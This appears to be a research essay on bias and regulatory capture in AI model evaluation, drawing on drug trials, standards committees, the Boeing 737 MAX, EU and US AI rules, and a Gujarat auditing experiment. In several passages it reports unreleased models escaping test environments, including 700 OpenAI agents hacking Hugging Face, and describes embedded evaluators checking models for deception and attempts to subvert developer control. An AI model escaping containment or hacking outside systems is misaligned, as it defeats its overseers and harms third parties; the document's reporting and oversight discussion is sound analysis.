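Oostrom estimates that differences in dose, trial length and patients explain 4% of the effect, although the margin of error allows for as much as 45%. Unpublished trials seem to matter much more. Adding an estimate of the missing trials reduced the effect by 50% to 90%, depending on the assumptions. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other rules and habits were changing at the same time.

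Most of Oostrom's trials tested antidepressants, and the antipsychotic trials were too few to show a significant effect of their own, so these results do not directly contradict Heres and colleagues' suspicions about dose. But the results suggest that outsiders who examine only the design of published tests could miss most of a bias. For AI, the equivalent of the missing trials would be benchmarks that a lab ran and did not report, or the private models it tested on Chatbot Arena.

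Researchers could also use Oostrom's method on AI models, by comparing the results that each developer publishes for the same pair of models with those that independent evaluators publish. The independent results matter because a comparison between two competing sponsors combines two opposite biases. In Oostrom's data, the effect was 83% when the comparison used only industry-funded trials, and 39% for drug pairs that also had trials without a sponsor.

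### What commercial stakes did to standards committees

Technical standards differ because a committee has to agree on one before anyone can use it. Microsoft faced this problem when it sought approval for Office Open XML, the file format of its Office software. Some governments were reluctant to keep public documents in a format that one company controlled, and a competing format, OpenDocument, was already an international standard. Directions on Microsoft (2007) noted that approval would give Office Open XML the same status as OpenDocument and help Microsoft answer those critics.

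The format went through a fast-track procedure at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards. National standards bodies had five months to consider a specification of about 6,000 pages, or roughly 40 a day. To pass, it needed two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against it. It met neither condition in September 2007. Linux Magazine's *Microsoft's OOXML is an ISO Standard* reports that 26% of votes were against it.

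After a meeting in February 2008 to resolve technical objections, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes. IP-Watch's *Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard* (2008) reports 24 participating members in favour, eight against and nine abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so support reached 75%, although only 59% of participating members voted yes. Opposition among all voting countries fell to 14%. If three of the 24 supporters had voted no, the proposal would have failed.

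Some countries may have changed their votes because the February meeting had dealt with their objections. Others faced accusations of a flawed process. eWeek reports that the chairman of Norway's committee asked ISO to suspend the country's yes vote while the government investigated why the vote had changed. EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* reports that the European Commission questioned several national bodies about alleged irregularities. Norway's vote alone could not have changed the outcome, and national bodies' appeals later in 2008 did not stop the standard.

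Some critics had commercial interests too. Google, which supported OpenDocument and used it in its own products, welcomed the failure of the first vote (Google, 2007). As with AMD and SYSmark, much of the scrutiny came from competitors, whose technical objections could be valid even though they wanted the proposal to fail.

The Office Open XML dispute is a single case, but *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured the effect of commercial interests across many committees of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that computers use to communicate over the internet. A committee's chair decides when there is "rough consensus", without counting votes. Between 1993 and 2001, as the internet became commercial, the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about 50% to over 80%.

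Slower decisions might simply have reflected harder technical problems. To allow for this, Simcoe used a second type of document that IETF committees publish, which gives information but does not tell anyone what to build. It goes through the same review, but companies have much less reason to fight over it. In simplified form, the comparison is:

days to agreement = a + b × company share + c × standard + d × (company share × standard)

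Here "standard" is 1 for a proposed standard and 0 for an informational document. The coefficient b measures how much delays grow with companies' participation for both types of document, and d measures the extra delay for standards. Simcoe estimated d at 7.8 days per percentage point, so a 30-point rise in participation added about 234 days, or eight months, to a typical standard.

The method assumes that informational documents face no commercial conflict and that committees do not move contested proposals into that category. Simcoe checked the second assumption by predicting each proposal's intended category from the wording of its first draft. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer still, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in a compromise.

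Some delay is useful because designs improve while people argue. In Simcoe's model, committees wait too long only when members gain from having their own technology chosen and cannot cheaply compensate the losers. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) analyses one option that might help, a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks.

The voting rule therefore affects the form commercial pressure takes. When a majority can decide, as at ISO, a company has reason to seek the last few votes, so someone looking for undue influence on an AI testing standard should check for late changes of vote. When a committee needs broad consensus, a company that dislikes a proposal can gain by holding out, so they should check for long delays instead.

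### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI benchmarks become outdated much faster than these precedents allow for. The hardest tier of FrontierMath was saturated within 14 months of its launch. Oracle's results were withdrawn 18 months after the accusation against it, and the average IETF standard took just over two years to reach agreement. If a committee of competing labs took that long, it might approve a test that every leading model could already pass. Such a committee would do better to agree on rules for disclosure and auditing, which can stay useful longer than any set of questions.

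Some computing benchmarks have lasted because they have no maximum score. The Transaction Processing Performance Council approved its TPC-C database benchmark in 1992 and still listed it as current in 2019. The top result rose from 54 transactions per minute in 1992 to 52,871 in early 1998. A test of 500 programming problems, by contrast, can't measure further improvement once a model solves them all. AI benchmarks that measure speed, cost or wins against other models could last longer, though labs could still learn how to do well on them.

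AI models also change more quickly than drugs. Effexor and Prozac remained the same molecules over the years that researchers compared them, so evidence could accumulate. OpenAI released a major model about every seven weeks between late 2025 and mid-2026, and its harness can change between releases. By the time outsiders find a fault in a comparison, customers may be choosing between newer models. This favours checks before publication, like the database council's audits, but a two-month audit would delay a launch by longer than the usual gap between OpenAI's models.

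On the other hand, outsiders can often repeat an AI test cheaply. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million, while ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra cost less than $30,000 each. Heres and colleagues could only suspect that a dose had changed a result, but Parupudi could test the harness's effect by changing it. If a lab leaves a well-known public benchmark out of its announcement, someone else can run it within days, whereas a drug company's unpublished trial may stay hidden for decades.

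This advantage disappears when the questions are secret, the lab restricts access to the model, or people have to grade the answers. Repeating GDPval's human grading for one model would take experts roughly 2,000 hours and cost about $200,000, assuming a rate of $100 an hour.

Labs also have more control over the measurement than drug companies usually do. The antipsychotic trials used standard symptom scales, so a sponsor could choose the dose and the comparator but did not invent the scale. A lab with an in-house benchmark can choose the test settings, the models it compares and the benchmark itself. That gives it more room for bias, so the percentages from medicine cannot serve as estimates for AI.

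## What labs ask of legislators and standards bodies

A testing law that favours its author binds everyone it covers, including companies that opposed it, whereas a benchmark with the same bias misleads its readers. Critics of labs' lobbying often call it regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shifts rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars disagree about how much evidence that accusation needs.

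### How to prove regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He judged a rule's real purpose by who gained from it.

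Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject looking for a rule's winners as a way to detect capture, because nearly every regulation makes somebody richer. For example, large firms stopped asking for changes to US limits on cotton dust in factories once they had complied. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the limits lasted.

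They ask for three kinds of evidence instead:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it is wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift

Even a frank private document may not prove that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated railroads, because it would come to see things the industry's way. Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it records only a prediction, not what the commission later did.

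They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having. A weakly captured rule therefore needs repair rather than repeal.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that researchers have failed to find an objective test for capture because the usual definitions depend on a value judgment. In the economics publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining capture by reference to statutes, as moving policy away from what the legislature intended. This works better in Europe, where critics can compare later rules with the AI Act. The United States has no comparable federal statute on testing AI models, and labs are helping to draft one.

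### What investigators needed in the Boeing case

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much evidence a strong case requires. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of its certification work. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

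The public interest can be judged against federal law, which requires a manufacturer to show that its aircraft is safe. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported evidence of pressure and motive. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave Boeing a reason to play down any new software. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

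Even this record does not fit the definition neatly. Delegation was decades old and had a legitimate purpose, and the deception evaded the rules without changing them. Boeing lobbied for a law that widened delegation, but Congress passed it in October 2018, more than a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft, so the law cannot explain the failure to scrutinise MCAS. A jury acquitted the only person prosecutors charged. Congress treated the problem as weak capture, and its 2020 reform kept delegation but tightened the FAA's supervision of the manufacturers' employees.

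AI labs also do most of the testing of their own products, because they too have the staff and the access. Outsiders have much less evidence about the labs than the committee had about Boeing, because nobody has yet used a subpoena to obtain a lab's internal messages about a testing rule.

### Two charges that point in opposite directions

Some critics accuse labs of seeking strict testing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, while others say labs want weak rules they can meet without changing anything. Different documents would support each charge.

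| | Strict rules to burden rivals | Weak rules to protect the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Support for licences or expensive tests with no exemption for small companies | Requests to replace legal duties with voluntary ones |
| Draft laws | Edits that remove exemptions or subsidies | Edits that remove duties or raise the standard of proof |
| Internal messages | Estimates of what the rule would cost competitors | Assurances that the company already complies |
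| Evidence against | The rule spares small companies | The lab asks for duties that it does not yet meet |

OpenAI attracted both charges within a few months. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models, though he added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies. A month later *Time* published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI had argued to EU officials that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a forum post, cites the paper as an example of lobbying to escape strict legal requirements. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI thought that only future models would be dangerous. They also suited OpenAI, because together they would have postponed its legal duties.

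People who study AI policy worry more about weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, whose main concern was that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised certain goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, which includes companies setting the default measures and standards. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and nine mentioned information management. These figures reflect which channels the experts considered important before most of the events described below. They do not measure how much any channel changed a rule.

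*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, goes further, identifying 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common are attempts to shape public debate and violations or contentious readings of existing law. Many of these may harm the public, but violating a law is different from interpreting it contentiously, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the attempts to shape debate had changed a policy.

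*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests the common theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. It covers 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a rate not reliably different from other groups'.

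So the public comments do not support the theory, at least when technical information is measured by citations. But a lab can shape a testing rule without citing anything, by proposing a well-chosen definition. Businesses also get help from trade associations, which usually speak for industry and cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did. The business category covers companies of every kind, so the few labs in it could behave differently from the average. The comments also leave out meetings and draft text that companies share privately with legislators, which have provided the most revealing evidence about labs.

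### David Sacks's accusation and the cost of compliance

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The month before, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

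Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A smaller company that trains a very large model still has a few reporting duties, but the law exempts it from the main requirements. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to choose such a law. Sacks was right that Anthropic had lobbied for regulation, but he offered no evidence that it did so to crush start-ups.

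His broader worry has precedents in the drug and banking industries. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observed that established drug companies handle the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators do. He also linked the exit of many small US banks to the Dodd-Frank reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Both sets of rules may still have benefited the public overall.

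Size thresholds weaken this effect for AI. Suppose a law requires an outside evaluation every six months, each evaluation costs $1 million, and companies earning under $500 million are exempt.

| Annual revenue | Yearly cost of evaluations | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | nothing | 0% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | $2 million | 0.004% |

The smallest covered company bears a hundred times the relative burden of the largest, but 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to drive it out of the market. Without the exemption, the start-up would pay 10% of its revenue. A critic who suspects a lab of using regulation to keep out competitors should therefore check first where the lab wants the threshold, and then whether it tries to lower it.

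Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Critics who say labs favor weak rules can fairly quote this, because a law that codifies existing practice requires little change from the companies that support it. But such a law also stops a lab from abandoning the practice when competition increases. As in the cotton-dust case, a company's comfort with a rule is consistent with both explanations.

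The technology industry's record is also an argument against the charge that labs seek strict rules to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. This concession is more credible because the paper opposes a centralised AI regulator, and fear of moats would have supported its case.

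Political spending also leans towards lighter rules. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched with over $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Ordinary lobbying is harder to compare with public statements, because US disclosure forms list the sums spent and the bills discussed but not what the company asked for.

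### Lab influence on Europe's code and standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail on testing to a code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations, and to technical standards, which do the same for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Both give companies a chance to change what the law means in practice.

Independent experts drafted the code, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, criticised this in 2025 as privileged access. The criticism is weaker because the Act says the AI Office may invite developers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and others "may support the process". By Carpenter's measure, the extra access followed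 the statute, so an objection to it is also an objection to the Act.

The second draft of the code, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks to consider. This change helped labs by narrowing their duties, but the drafters may have made it because they thought discrimination depends less on a model's capability than biological or cyber risks do. To attribute the change to lobbying, a researcher would need the labs' written comments and some evidence that the drafters relied on them.

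The final code, published in July 2025, kept the requirement that qualified outside evaluators test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or its developer has looked for an evaluator and found none. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives labs little reason to help increase their number.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, though Google warned when signing that the rules could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta was also judging the code against the statute, but claimed that the drafters had departed from it in the opposite direction. These differences make it hard to describe the code as something "the industry" wanted.

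JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the AI Act's standards. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 committee members it identified worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four members, Google at least three and Amazon two.

Defenders of the system answer that companies employ many of the people who know how to build and test AI, and that membership is open through national standards bodies. These bodies also cast the formal votes, so having four employees on the committee does not give Microsoft four votes. The European Commission must then assess a standard before companies can rely on it to show they comply with the law.

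These replies address voting better than drafting. A company can pay an engineer to spend months drafting the first version of a test procedure, while a small charity usually cannot. But the membership figures are evidence only that companies had an opportunity to influence the standards. They include consultants, whose clients may be on any side, and they don't show that any requirement was weakened. The standards also missed their original deadline of April 2025. Simcoe's study of internet standards suggests that commercial conflict lengthens such delays, but writing standards for a new technology would probably have been slow anyway.

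### The US voluntary testing framework

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between the government and AI companies, along with relief from state laws. A June 2026 executive order called for something close to that partnership, a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

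Lawfare concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government had created a licensing system in all but name. It reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

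The framework's label therefore supports the charge of weak rules, but its first weeks hardly do, because an industry that had captured its regulator would not expect to lose its best products for 19 days. One lab could still have gained from a rival's trouble, but nothing in the public record links the withdrawal to lobbying by a competitor.

The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without its terms, outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs, whether labs helped choose them, or whether every lab faces the same ones. Secrecy may protect sensitive security tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for regulatory capture.

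### What Anthropic asked for in public and in private

Anthropic's public position on testing laws has become stricter. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to amend the bill SB 1047 so that the state would punish companies for causing catastrophes instead of deciding in advance what precautions they should take (discussed in the forum post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*). In July 2025 the company still opposed rigid government standards, arguing that "evaluation methods become outdated within months", according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025).

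By June 2026, Anthropic wanted compulsory outside evaluation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block dangerous models, with powers "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". The company attributed the change to rapid advances in AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed to other possible reasons for the timing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, and Congress was negotiating over whether to override state AI laws.

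On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company's name does not appear in the draft's 37 pages, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), but Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, confirmed that it had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. The draft makes a good test case because Anthropic (2026) had published a detailed framework four months earlier. Readers can compare the draft with the company's own account of what the public interest requires, without having to settle that question themselves.

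| | Public framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, and possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Evaluators' pay | Public money or a shared industry fund | The lab may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Choice of evaluator | Possibly random assignment, to prevent "evaluator shopping" | The lab chooses |
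| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from one of three causes |
| Who can block it | An agency or a court, as alternatives | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State safety laws | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

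The three causes are a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Even if the government wins in court, the first suspension lasts 45 days.

On some points, the documents differ less than the table suggests. The framework only recommended "exploring" licences for evaluators, listed court approval as one possible safeguard against abuse of power, and said legislators could begin with a lighter approach. The clearest contradiction concerns state laws. The framework accepted overriding them only in return for a federal law that met or exceeded its strongest measures, while the draft overrode them without including many of those measures.

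### Objections to the draft, and Anthropic's answer

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 that, like the draft, requires outside evaluators and overrides state laws on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, whereas the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set any. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicts that, without such standards, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Lerner and Tirole's model of certifiers predicts the same when customers cannot tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

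The draft also makes a dangerous model hard to stop. The Commerce Department would have to make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question without deferring to either. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the court must consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the bill would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

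Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. A company that wanted only the weakest possible law would have had no reason to add them.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language that left out some of what Anthropic wants. He promised to revise the part on state laws so that states could, for example, still set standards for evaluators. He said that the blocking power needed protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He defended the damage thresholds as a copy of California's. That defence is incomplete, because SB 53 uses its thresholds to define the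 risks that companies must assess and report, while the draft uses them to decide when a court may act and adds that the danger must be imminent.

Mowshowitz thought the draft that Anthropic circulated to legislators asked for too little. He argued that such a draft shows what a company is asking for, so this one suggested that Anthropic would accept even less. He also thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI risks are irreversible. The government would depend heavily on an evaluator that the lab had picked, which might be its only source of information from inside the company.

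On 7 December 2026, Amodei acknowledged mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports him saying that congressional offices had requested the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task. The staff who wrote the draft acted for Anthropic, so their choices are evidence of what the company was willing to ask for. If his account is accurate, those choices are weaker evidence of a plan by its leaders.

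By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the draft is an attempt to influence policy but not yet capture, because Congress has enacted none of it. It is unusually good evidence that a lab acted, and that its private requests differed from its public ones. That evidence favours the charge that labs want weak rules. A company trying to keep out competitors would have wanted licensed evaluators and expensive audits, but this draft allowed cheap audits. Its computing threshold for a "frontier model" was a tenth of SB 53's, so it would cover more developers, but it reserved the main duties for the largest.

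Hashim suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself from the executive branch more than from regulation in general, a motive that neither charge describes. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, and by September the company was circulating a bill that would require officials to persuade a judge first. Cimino's remark about abuse fits this explanation, though he also said that the bill would leave export controls in place, and the government had used those powers in June. The self-certified evaluators are harder to explain as protection against officials, and suggest that convenience or cost also mattered.

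### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called within days of one another for slower development of the most advanced AI. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* connects these calls to several incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, including one in which 700 OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

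On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. This accusation differs from both charges about regulation because companies that agree among themselves to slow down do not need to capture a regulator. They could save on research and computing while customers waited longer for better models.

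Similar public statements are not enough to prove an agreement under US antitrust law, which requires evidence that the companies did not reach the same view independently. The incidents are an obvious reason they might have reached it independently. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would reduce competition. Private messages about release dates or training plans would be much stronger evidence for the subscribers than the speeches.

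The suit matters for evaluation standards because labs could use a shared test to coordinate. If they all agreed not to release a model until it passed, the test would affect how fast the whole industry released models, whether its purpose was safety or profit. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could let labs share test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour while forbidding them to discuss prices or launch dates.

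## Which safeguards work, and which ones AI labs now accept

Anthropic's draft bill would let a lab choose and pay the evaluator of its own models. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors the same way for years. Then, in a large experiment, the state's regulator and a team of economists changed the terms for half of the plants. That experiment provides the strongest evidence on whether such safeguards work.

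### Auditors the plant could not choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons and measures the plant's pollution. An audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them all.

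The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants in each region, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to accept an auditor assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
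- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well the original readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

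The checks could be infrequent and still pose a serious threat. If each report has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 11% chance of avoiding a check on all of them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have separate, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A lab that still chooses its evaluator but no longer pays it has adopted only part of the package, and the experiment does not show that this part works alone.

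The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and two differences matter for AI. First, the agency could check an auditor's reading by taking another at the same place. A second evaluator can repeat a benchmark run in much the same way, but nobody can remeasure the risk that a lab will lose control of its models. Second, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods of measurement, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could verify. The Gujarat system is therefore a better model for checking scores than for checking judgments about safety.

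The other difference is enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or disconnect its water and electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants with readings far above the limit. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. Honest reports about AI models may have much less effect if no one has to act on them.

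### Announcing a trial before running it

Medicine has a different safeguard, aimed at selective disclosure. Researchers register a trial in a public database before they have results and state which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and emphasise the best. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome, it has a 22% chance of appearing beneficial on at least one of ten independent outcomes.

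*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. The public register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so the fall is consistent with registration having stopped researchers from choosing a flattering outcome after seeing the results.

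The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody randomly assigned trials to register. Other things changed around the same time: patients in later trials may already have been taking effective heart drugs, which left a new treatment less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first. Registration could explain most of the fall or only a small part of it. Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began requiring registration also suggests that registration helped, but it has the same weakness.

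A lab could copy drug-trial registration by naming its benchmarks, harness and number of attempts before testing a new model, and then publishing every result. But a lab can run a public benchmark overnight and see the score before deciding whether to "register" the test, which is harder to do with a drug trial because it needs patients and takes months. Registration would therefore work best when someone outside the lab sees every run. Arena, for example, knows how many private variants each lab enters on its leaderboard, and could publish the number without relying on the labs' honesty.

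### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have recently accepted a different safeguard, letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Previously, outside evaluators did most of their testing shortly before a model's release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final candidates. It named the US and UK government institutes and several private evaluators, and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant".

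Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late. A model can cause harm while a company is still using it internally, and the danger depends partly on how the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that final-version tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, because these arose much earlier in development.

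In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of their AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices, with about the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

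OpenAI announced its choice of four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

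The table compares some of these arrangements with government testing and with Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Access | Control over publication | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact some categories | Evidence comes largely from Anthropic |
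| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | OpenAI's records and Apollo's own tests |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI supplies computing | A handful of models and selected internal tests | As for Apollo, and no results on internal-only models | Mostly OpenAI's own tests |
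| UK and US institutes | Governments | Taxpayers | Largely by agreement with each lab | Terms largely unpublished | An institute can keep its own items secret |
| Epoch AI (FrontierMath) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch can test any model | Epoch can publish its results | OpenAI owns the problems, and Epoch keeps some solutions secret |

Labs therefore choose the evaluator in every arrangement except those run by governments. No lab has accepted the random assignment used in Gujarat. A lab cannot dismiss a government institute or cut its budget, but it may still be able to limit what the institute sees. This is hard to judge in the United States because the administration has refused to publish the terms of its testing framework.

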